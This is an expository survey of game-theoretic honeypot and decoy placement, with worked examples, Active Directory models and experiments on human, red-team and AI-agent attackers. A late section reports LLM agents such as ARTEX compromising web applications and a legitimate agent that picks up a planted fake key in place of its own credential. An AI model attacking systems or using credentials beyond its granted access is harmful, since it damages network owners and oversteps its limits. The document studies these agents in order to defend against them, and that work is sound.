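Suppose a network has a database worth 5,000 and a server worth 2,500, and the defender can add one honeypot that copies either. Touching the honeypot ends the attack, but the attacker keeps whatever they have already stolen.

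| Honeypot copies | Expected loss if the attacker can reach both but attacks only one | Expected loss if the only way to the database is through the server |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| The database | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| The server | 5,000 | 3,750 |

A defender who solved the one-attack game would copy the database and expect to lose at most 2,500. If the attacker can go through the server, the expected loss doubles to 5,000. Copying the server would have been better, because a fake server helps protect everything behind it, while a fake database protects only the database.

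This depends on the server being the only way in. If a remote-access gateway worth 2,000 also leads to the database, an attacker facing a fake server goes through the gateway, takes the database and tries the servers last, for an expected loss of 8,250. A fake database is now the better choice, with an expected loss of 7,000. A honeypot helps most where the attacker's routes meet and where there are few real machines the attacker might pick instead.

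The minimax theorem also applies to attacks with several steps. A complete plan, including what to do when a step fails, counts as one choice, and there are finitely many plans. A zero-sum game over whole plans therefore has a value and gives the defender a guarantee, but the large number of plans can make the game hard to solve.

### How the attacker plans

An attack graph maps the steps by which an intruder can move from an entry point to a goal. It lists actions, such as exploiting a particular flaw, with the conditions each one needs and what it makes possible. Software can generate the graph from network scans. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*, give each action a success probability and a cost that the attacker incurs whether or not the action succeeds.

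In their example, getting into the internal network is worth 100 and the database behind it is worth 1,000. There are two ways in and two ways to attack the database:

| Action | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send a malicious email | 0.23 | 2 |
| Exploit the firewall | 0.27 | 5 |
| Exploit the database remotely | 0.45 | 5 |
| Guess the database password | 0.21 | 9, plus 11 to prepare a word list |

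The attacker plans backwards. Guessing the password gains 0.21 × 1,000 − 20 = 190 on average. Trying the remote exploit first, and guessing the password if it fails, gains 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.55 × 190 − 5, or about 550, so getting in is worth 650. Exploiting the firewall is then worth about 170. Sending the email first, and exploiting the firewall if it fails, is worth 0.23 × 650 + 0.77 × 170 − 2, or about 279.

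Now suppose the defender adds one honeypot and there is one real machine of each kind. The same calculation gives the attacker 157 if the honeypot copies the database, 211 if it copies the firewall and 223 if it copies the workstation that receives the email. Copying the database is best for the defender here because the two ways into the network meet there.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, because the attacker must choose an order for the actions. Durkota and colleagues prove a rule that removes much of this work. Among actions with the same effect, the attacker should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost, which is why the email comes before the firewall. When several steps must all succeed, the attacker should start with low-cost steps that are likely to fail, because a failure there saves the cost of the rest. The rule does not hold for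 actions that might touch a honeypot, so if the defender copies the workstation, the attacker should try the firewall first.

With this and other shortcuts, their program solved a graph of 36 actions in 406 seconds. A general-purpose planner took 1,951.

### Which machines to copy

In this first model, the defender picks a fixed set of honeypots. The attacker knows how many machines of each kind are fake, but not which ones. Durkota and colleagues applied it to a small business network with a database worth 5,000, a server worth 2,500, a remote-access gateway worth 2,000 and groups of workstations worth 1,000.

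With one honeypot, the defender should copy the server, which is a bottleneck. A second honeypot should copy the gateway, and only a third should copy the database. If a honeypot costs 2% of the value of the machine it copies, the best number is six, because any more would cost more than they save. Choosing at random which machines to copy roughly doubled the defender's loss.

The inputs to such a model are guesses, so Durkota and colleagues also tested the effect of errors. When every probability, cost and value could be wrong by up to 30%, a defender with six honeypots did about 17% worse than one with the right numbers. Errors in the success probabilities did the most harm, while errors in the attacker's costs did almost none, probably because the costs were at most 200 and the machines were worth thousands.

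A later model drops the assumption that the attacker knows the real network. As in the Honeypot Selection Game, chance draws the network from a prior, and the attacker sees real machines and honeypots together. Durkota and colleagues note that finding the best randomized defence in games of this type is NP-hard, and that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the size of the network. They therefore compared several approximations, including the four zero-sum versions described earlier. This was the result for a business network with five real machines and two honeypots, against an attacker who responds optimally:

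| Method | Expected loss | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any strategy | 643 | 2.9 |
| Linear program that lets the defender advise the attacker | 645 | 3.2 |
| Original game, adding attack plans one by one | 654 | 6,027 |
| Zero-sum, counting both sides' costs | 656 | 1.5 |
| Zero-sum, counting only the attacker's costs | 665 | 1.5 |
| Zero-sum, counting only the honeypots' costs | 676 | 1.3 |
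| Zero-sum, ignoring costs | 689 | 1.3 |
| Assume that the attacker knows the network | 699 | 1.4 |

The linear program assumes that the defender can privately recommend an attack that the attacker has good reason to follow. This power can only help the defender, so the program gives a lower bound on the defender's loss. Dropping the recommendations and keeping the placement probabilities gives a real strategy, which was nearly optimal here. However, the program needs a list of every attack plan that could be best, and making that list took most of the running time on larger networks.

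Of the four zero-sum versions, the one that counts only the honeypots' costs keeps the minimax guarantee on the defender's total loss. It cost about 5% more than the lower limit. Its guaranteed maximum loss may be above 676, because the guarantee also covers attackers who ignore the cost of an attack.

The best strategy relies on making one network look like another a small fraction of the time. In one network, the defender adds a fake workstation and a fake server, and the attacker can reach the database through either a workstation or a server. Both routes carry a 50% risk, so the attacker goes through the server, which is worth more, and the defender loses 600. If the owner of a different network makes that network look like this one 3.7% of the time, the workstation route becomes slightly safer. The attacker then takes that route and leaves the server alone, and the loss in the original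 network falls to 538.

Durkota and colleagues found a similar effect in a case study of a TV company, using a network from a Swedish defence exercise. The attacker wants the studio computer, worth 1,000, and loses 200 if caught. A defender with two honeypots should make both copies of the studio computer, although these are the most expensive to build. With three, the defender should randomize between two sets of honeypots, only one of which includes a copy of adtv, a PC that is a useful stepping stone for the attacker.

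If the attacker sees two adtv machines, one of them fake, attacking one is worth the 50% risk. If the attacker sees only one, it is real, but the attacker thinks it is fake with probability 0.65, because owners without such a machine often add a fake one. The attacker therefore attacks a different machine. The defender's expected loss is 412, including the cost of the honeypots. This prediction assumes a rational attacker who shares the prior, and it isn't a guarantee because of the attack costs and the capture penalty.

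### Active Directory

These networks are far smaller than the permission graphs of real companies. Most large companies manage accounts and access with Microsoft's Active Directory. The nodes of its attack graph are users, computers and groups. An edge means that whoever controls one node can take over another, for instance because an administrator's password is still in a computer's memory. The attacker starts from an ordinary account and tries to reach Domain Admin, which controls the whole domain.

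*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) places honeypots on such graphs against two kinds of attacker. One can't spot honeypots and picks one of the shortest paths at random. The other spots every honeypot and goes around it, so the defender can stop it only by putting honeypots on every route from its starting point. In both cases, the defender tries to minimize the attacker's average success rate over a set of possible starting points.

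Ngo proves that the problem is NP-hard against attackers who can't spot honeypots. Against attackers who spot them all, it is W[1]-hard in the number of honeypots, so an exact method probably gets much slower on large networks with each honeypot added. The proof of W[1]-hardness uses starting points with exactly two routes each, and the defender must block both routes to cut off a starting point. With *b* honeypots, the defender can cut off at most *b*(*b* − 1)/2 starting points, and reaches that number only if every two of the *b* nodes with honeypots share a starting point. Finding such a group of nodes is a well-known hard problem.

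However, real Active Directory graphs are close to trees, so placing honeypots on them is much easier than in the worst case. Ngo's integer program (a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) took about 15 seconds to place ten honeypots on a graph with 137,315 nodes and 1.5 million edges, assuming attackers can't spot the honeypots.

The best placement depends heavily on the attacker. These are the success rates with ten honeypots on a synthetic network of 3,123 nodes:

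| Placement designed for | Attacker who spots no honeypots | Attacker who spots all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who spot none | 14.4% | 99.2% |
| An even mix of the two | 40.9% | 63.0% |
| Attackers who spot all | 46.8% | 60.6% |

On the largest graph, ten honeypots could not cut off a single starting point, so the attacker who spots them all always succeeded.

The guarantee holds only in the bottom row, and only weakly. No attacker does better than one who sees every honeypot, so 60.6% is a limit for all attackers if the starting point is random. An attacker who can choose a starting point that is still connected will always succeed. The model also leaves out the attacker that minimax strategies are designed for, who knows the placement probabilities but not the placement drawn. Ngo's defender uses one fixed placement, and randomizing might do better against that attacker.

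The graph also changes whenever someone logs in or out. Ngo found that a placement optimized for one snapshot of the graph did worse over time than one optimized for many. On a synthetic graph with random logins, attackers who spot honeypots succeeded 97.2% of the time against a placement based on one snapshot and 88.9% of the time against one based on 50. With ten honeypots and real login records from one organisation, the average success rate of the two kinds of attacker was 5.8%. The rate rose during working hours, when more people were logged in and the graph had more paths.

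A second model in the thesis instead measures warning time, the time between the first alarm and the attacker reaching Domain Admin. The attacker sees the decoys and picks the route that leaves the least warning time. The optimum is therefore the warning time that the best fixed placement guarantees whichever route the attacker takes. Finding it is also NP-hard, and Ngo uses a search method that may miss it.

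### A bluff that unfolds over time

In Pan and colleagues' game, a defender divides resources between a true asset and decoys. They test it on a 4 × 4 grid with two assets, A and B. A is the true asset with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. At each step the attacker moves one square and the defender adds one unit of resources to either asset. The defender gains 1 for each unit on the true asset and loses 25 if the attacker reaches it.

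If A is the true asset, the defender's first unit goes to A with probability 0.71. If B is, the first unit still goes to A with probability 0.16. An attacker who sees a unit go to A therefore believes that A is the true asset with probability

$$\frac{0.2\times0.71}{0.2\times0.71+0.8\times0.16}=0.53$$

Regardless of which asset is real, the defender then keeps adding to A, so the attacker learns nothing more before the fork in the path. At the fork, the defender loses about 9.6 on average whichever asset the attacker heads for, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. Over the whole game the defender loses 16.68, compared with 20.6 if the attacker knew the real asset from the start.

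The minimax guarantee holds in full here. The game is zero-sum, and Pan and colleagues prove that a pair of linear programs gives its value and an optimal strategy for each side, however many steps it has. An optimal defender has an expected loss of at most 16.68, whatever the attacker does. A defender who always adds to the true asset also loses 16.68 against the equilibrium attacker, but loses 20.6 to an attacker who notices the habit, so equilibrium results alone would not show the benefit of the guarantee.

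The guarantee holds only if the prior is correct, and the defender must see where the attacker is at every step to follow the strategy. On a computer network, defenders often don't know the attacker's location until the attacker touches a decoy. The linear program also grows exponentially with the number of steps, because it needs separate variables for every possible history of moves.

### Language models in place of a solver

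The language models that Sayed and colleagues trained to predict the solver's answers did much better after some changes to the network than after others. This table gives the average extra loss that the best possible attacker could cause after one machine leaves:

| Method | The machine was on an attack path | The machine was on no attack path |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 7 | 11 |
| Best trained model | 433 | 91 |
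| Random placement | 451 | 497 |

When the departure changed the attacker's routes, the best model barely beat random placement, and the other five trained models did worse than random. Nearly all of the improvement came from departures that left the routes unchanged. Sayed and colleagues interpret this as the models learning which changes matter, but it could also come from overlap between the training and test data. They split their examples at random, so different departures from the same network could appear in both. Departures that affect no route leave almost the same game, so a model may have already been trained on the answer.

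The minimax guarantee still holds for the game. Because the game is zero-sum and departures in the model don't depend on what either side does, a defender who solves each new network as it appears also minimizes the total loss, provided that each placement is a new secret draw. The trained models don't have this guarantee. Against the best attacker, the defender loses 373 on average with the linear program's strategy and 581 with the best model's. 28% of that model's answers were not valid sets of probabilities.

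A defender could recover a guarantee for each answer by calculating the expected loss on every attack path and taking the largest. This is much less work than solving the game, as long as the paths are few enough to list. If this loss is higher than it would be with random placement, the defender can discard the answer.

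## How people and AI agents behave when they face honeypots

The attacker in the zero-sum model knows the defender's probabilities, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the target with the highest average payoff. Real intruders probably don't do any of this exactly. The minimax guarantee holds even so, but a defender who knows what mistakes attackers make may be able to lose less than the value of the game.

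### Fifty rounds against three defences

Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, recruited 304 people online to attack a network of five nodes for 50 rounds. In each round the defender secretly turned some of the nodes into honeypots, within a fixed budget, and the participant attacked one node or passed. Participants gained points for attacking a real node and lost points for attacking a honeypot. The screen showed the possible gain and loss for every node, but participants learned only the result of their own attack. They earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $3.25, depending on their score.

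Each participant faced one of three defences. The first always protected nodes 2 and 5, which were worth the most. The second chose a new set of honeypots at random each round, using fixed probabilities. The third was a learning program that recorded how much it had earned from captures at each node. It protected the set of nodes with the best record within its budget, with a bonus for nodes it had seldom tried.

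| Defence | People | Their average score | Average for random attacks | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always nodes 2 and 5 | 101 | 612 | 50 | 750 |
| Fixed random mix | 100 | 248 | 112 | 447 |
| Learning program | 103 | 173 | – | – |

People quickly found the unprotected nodes when the defence never changed. Against the random mix, they did better than chance but got little more than half of what was available. Their best plan was to attack node 4 in every round, even right after hitting a honeypot there, but many moved to another node after a loss. The learning program did clearly better than the random mix only after about 20 rounds.

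The random mix can't be a Nash equilibrium of the game that people played, although Gutierrez and colleagues call it one. It leaves node 4 clearly the best target, so an attacker who knows this would always attack node 4. The defender's best response would then be to protect node 4 every time, but the mix protects it only 30% of the time.

The mix does solve a slightly different game. Each node has a value and a cost of attack, which the attacker pays whether or not the node is real. If we ignore the costs, the published mix makes nodes 2 to 5 worth 13.9 points each on average, exactly as a minimax strategy should. So it limits the value that an attacker can steal, but the experiment scored people on value minus costs. The last two columns below give a minimax mix for the game with costs included:

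| Node | Points if real | Points if a honeypot | Published mix: chance of a honeypot | Published mix: average points | Mix that counts costs: chance of a honeypot | Mix that counts costs: average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 30% | 5.5 | 48% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 20 | −20 | 65% | −6.1 | 43% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 44% | 3.9 | 48% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 15 | −5 | 30% | 8.9 | 60% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 20 | −15 | 60% | −1.1 | 49% | 2.9 |

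With the second mix, no attacker could average more than 147 points over 50 rounds, however much they learned, while people averaged 173 against the learning program. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that decoy systems must adapt to stop attackers from learning the defence, but their experiment compared the adaptive defence with a random mix calculated for the wrong game. A fixed random mix leaves an attacker nothing useful to learn if all the good targets give the same points on average.

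The learning program offers no guarantee either. Gutierrez and colleagues ran simulated attackers against it, and one that used Thompson sampling, a standard learning rule, averaged 332 points, nearly twice as much as people did. After the first few rounds, the program's record of captures determines its choices, so an attacker who knew the rule could predict most of the honeypots. Good results against people are therefore weak evidence of how well such a defence would work against software.

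### Network size and disguises

In *Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game* (Katakwar, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020), half the servers were always honeypots. Sixty people played 29 rounds each, with 20 people on each size of network. They could probe up to half of the servers and then choose to attack one or not attack at all. Attacking a real server gained 10 points, and attacking a honeypot lost 10.

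| Servers | Attacked a honeypot | Attacked a real server | Held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 28% | 52% |
| 6 | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| 12 | 50% | 47% | 3% |

A rational attacker would have no reason to treat networks of different sizes differently. In 14 of the 29 rounds every probe gave the opposite of the truth, and in the other 15 every probe was accurate, so an attacker who trusted the probes would be right 52% of the time on a network of any size. Attacking was almost exactly a fair bet, yet people attacked about half the time on the smallest network and nearly always on the larger ones. Katakwar and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, because people can recall what happened with two servers more easily than with twelve. The experiment did not test that explanation directly, and the incentives were weak. Participants received a flat fee of about 70 cents, and the top three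 scorers entered a prize draw.

One suggestion is to divide large networks into smaller ones. People hit real servers 28% of the time on the smallest network and 47% on the largest, so smaller networks would suit a defender who wants to minimize losses, if the result carries over to real intruders. But people also hit honeypots less than half as often on the smallest network as on the largest, so a defender who wants to study intruders would do worse.

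*Modeling the effects of different honeypot proportions in a deception-based security game* instead varied the proportion of honeypots in an experiment, again with 60 people. As the proportion rose, people attacked honeypots more often and also held off more often, as models that let the attacker walk away predict.

Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues ran the closest test of a game-theoretic design, reported in *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN*. They adapted the Cyber Deception Game of Schlenker and colleagues, in which the defender disguises real systems instead of adding fake ones. Thirty people, most with some training in cybersecurity, attacked networks of 12 virtual machines over five rounds. The defender used the disguises the game recommends against half of the attackers and random disguises against the other half.

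Participants scanned the network, then chose a machine and an exploit. Each exploit worked on only one kind of system, and systems were worth between 2 and 15 points. Everyone had a table showing how many systems of each kind used each disguise, so they knew as much as the powerful attacker in the theory. In one example, five machines looked like FreeBSD systems, but three were Avaya gateways worth 6 points each and two were Ubuntu machines worth 5 each. The Avaya exploit would work on three of the five, for an average gain of 3.6 points.

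People facing the recommended disguises attacked successfully somewhat more often (*p* = 0.10) and scored slightly fewer points (*p* = 0.43) than those facing the other defence, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

People preferred exploits that were likely to work, even when the reward was small. In the first round with the recommended disguises, the most popular target was a machine certain to yield 2 points, although it had the lowest expected payoff. Quantal response cannot explain this, because it assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

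In the 5, 4, 3 game, the same preference would lead attackers to choose the system worth 3, which the defender seldom fakes under the minimax mix. The defender's expected loss would be no higher than in equilibrium, but the defender would catch only about half as many attackers.

### Professional attackers

People recruited online may behave quite differently from experienced intruders. Researchers can rarely experiment on criminals, so they use red teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to attack their own networks.

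The largest such experiment is the Tularosa study, which Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed. Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a network with 50 real machines. For some, the network also held 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but never let an exploit succeed. Some participants also read a notice that there might be deception on the network. The analysis covers 123 people in four groups:

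| Group | People | Successful exploits reported, average | Detected EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no notice | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, notice | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no notice | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and notice | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and several real machines and decoys appeared vulnerable to it. The decoys hindered participants. In commands that named a particular machine, participants with decoys on their network targeted 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for those without. Six participants with decoys downloaded valuable files, compared with 13 without (*p* = 0.055).

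Half of the machines on the networks with decoys were fake, and 52% of the commands that named a machine there named a decoy. As a group, the professionals avoided decoys no better than chance. This supports the model's assumption that honeypots can pass for real systems, at least until someone tries to break in. It also suggests that simple decoys are enough to waste an intruder's time, although a defender would learn little from them about what the intruder does after getting in.

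The notice did not help participants avoid decoys. Those who had read it targeted an average of 3.4 decoys with the attack tool Metasploit, compared with 1.7 for those who had not. They also touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that some of them went looking for the deception, and one participant wrote of having wasted a lot of time on it. Participants who had not read the notice sometimes repeated a failed exploit many times, apparently blaming their tools. In the model, knowing that there are honeypots can only help the attacker, but in this experiment that knowledge seems to have been a distraction.

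The study tested many outcomes and left out most of the results that were not statistically significant, so a single *p*-value near 0.05 means little. Participants also had no fixed goal and faced no penalty for touching a decoy, which may have made them less careful than real intruders. However, the results for reported exploits and commands are consistent with each other and with another controlled experiment, *The Moonraker Study*, in which Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on the machines themselves stopped participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused.

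In *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'*, Reeves and Ashenden examined how the announcement of decoys alone affects an attacker's route. Ten offensive-security professionals studied a map of an Active Directory network with 972 nodes and planned a path from accounts they already controlled to Domain Admin. The researchers then falsely told them that some nodes were decoys and asked them to plan again.

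Four of the ten participants could not offer a second path. For the other six, the average path length rose from 6.7 nodes to 7.7, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109). No comparison group planned twice without hearing about decoys, so some of the increase could come from being asked again. The interviews suggest that avoiding suspected decoys may also have contributed. One participant had been pleased to find a session belonging to a default administrator account, but after the announcement wanted to avoid it as too tempting.

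Reeves and Ashenden also checked the paths against decoys placed by a method that Ngo and co-workers developed for attackers who can't recognise decoys. Six decoys were enough to catch every path, before and after the announcement. With fewer than six, the decoys caught fewer of the paths taken after the announcement. This suggests that a placement designed for unsuspecting attackers may still work against suspicious ones if there are enough decoys, but six pairs of paths on one network are too little evidence to be sure.

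### AI agents as attackers

Intruders now use AI agents too. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against two agents. One was Claude Opus 4.8 working alone. The other was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and espionage groups were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026.

The targets were web applications with known flaws, which the attacking agents had to find themselves. Before each attack, two defending AI agents read the application's source code, predicted where an attacker would probe, and planted fake pages and credentials. When the attacker touched a decoy, used a fake credential or sent an attack to one of the predicted places, the system redirected all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The comparison group had no defence.

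| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with the defence | Attack succeeded only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The system typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute. Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but they hit the copy. Across these runs and a second version of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly called another item a decoy.

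The fall in compromises is too large to be chance, but there are other reasons to discount it. Roh and colleagues ran each task once per condition. Nine of ARTEX's 40 runs against the defence on the first set of tasks were missing or invalid, and Claude Opus 4.8 attacked the same tasks the researchers had used to develop the defence. The system could always identify the attacker's requests, whereas a real intruder could change address and start again. Most importantly, the researchers did not compare the defence with simply blocking the attacker once the system had identified it. Blocking might have protected the real application just as well, though it would not have misled the attacker or kept it busy.

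In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran an experiment on stolen credentials with the kind of comparison that this one lacked. A small AI model with 4 billion parameters tried to export records from a mock service in 20 sessions under each of three conditions. In the first, a debugging page leaked the real key. In the second, the page was gone. In the third, the page gave out a fake key, and anyone who used it lost access for 15 minutes.

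| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker caught and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page gives out a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented all the thefts. The bait added no measurable protection, but it did catch almost every attacker. Under the standard payoff rule, which counts only the defender's losses, removing the leak scores the same with or without bait. A defender who places any value on captures would prefer to add the bait.

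The decoys that worked were placed where the agent had to look, but in an earlier trial with a larger model, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys elsewhere on the service. The agent ignored them all, read the real key and took the records in six requests. The trial had only one session for each of two kinds of decoy, but the result fits the theory, since an attacker with a sure route to the prize has no reason to try anything else.

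In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, chose it instead and lost its access. Honeypots rely on the assumption that innocent users leave them alone, which may become less true as companies let AI agents explore their networks.

Finally, some AI agents recognise honeypots and avoid them, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, note.

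### Exploiting mistakes and keeping the guarantee

None of these experiments had people or AI agents play the tiered zero-sum game. They show that attackers make mistakes, but how much a defender could gain from such mistakes in that kind of game has to be calculated.

In the 5, 4, 3 game, suppose that some attackers always go for the 5. To lose less than 2.553 to them, the defender must fake the 5 more often than the minimax mix does, which leaves the other two systems less protected. For each worst case the defender is willing to accept, the best plan against this habit is:

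| Largest expected loss accepted | Fake the 5 | Fake the 4 | Fake the 3 | Expected loss to an attacker who always takes the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.553 | 0.489 | 0.362 | 0.149 | 2.553 |
| 2.75 | 0.604 | 0.313 | 0.083 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step away from the minimax mix raises the worst case from 2.553 to 3 but halves the loss to the naive attacker. If the other attackers all know the defender's plan and respond as well as possible, the minimax mix is best when fewer than 25.5% of attackers are naive. The third plan is best between 25.5% and 44.4%, and above that the defender should always fake the 5.

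The habit has to be real and lasting, though, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that it is. People who got feedback soon found the gaps in a defence that never changed. Habits also differ between attackers, so false secrets that mislead one agent may not mislead another. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against the two versions of Roh and colleagues' defence, while ARTEX reported one as genuine in a quarter of its tasks.

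A defender who learns attackers' habits by watching them can also be tricked. While the defender plays the minimax mix, an attacker can take the 5 several times to look naive and lose nothing on average. Once the defender starts always faking the 5, the attacker can take the 4, certain that it is real.

Even when attackers do make a predictable mistake, exploiting it may increase captures without reducing losses. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues tried to exploit people's tendency to ignore how rare something is, which an attacker who follows Bayes' rule would not do. They had 33 skilled attackers search for valuable files on a simulated company network. One server had a plausible recent flaw, while the other was fully updated except for one program so old that no such server would normally run it. That mismatch should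 have made the second server look like a trap.

Each attacker did two sessions, and in one of them the suspicious server also held about 20 files that resembled the target. With those files present, the median number of interactions with that server rose from 40 to 104. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra activity may have come from there being more files to look at. The lure would have helped a defender who wanted to detect or study the intruder, but it did not measurably reduce thefts of the real target files (*p* = 0.55).

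A defender can exploit one kind of attacker mistake without giving up the minimax guarantee. In the game with systems worth 5, 4 and 1, the minimax strategy caps the expected loss at 2.222 and never disguises a honeypot as the system worth 1. An attacker who takes that system, like the volunteers who chose a certain 2 points, gains only 1. The defender has then lost 1.222 less than the guarantee allows, and can risk that amount on the next attack.

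If the defender makes a new secret draw each time, the next plan can have a worst case of 3.444, because 1 and 3.444 add up to twice 2.222. Under this plan, the defender fakes the 5 with probability 0.861 and the 4 otherwise, and loses only 0.69 on average to someone who then goes for the 5. But this works only if the defender notices the first theft.
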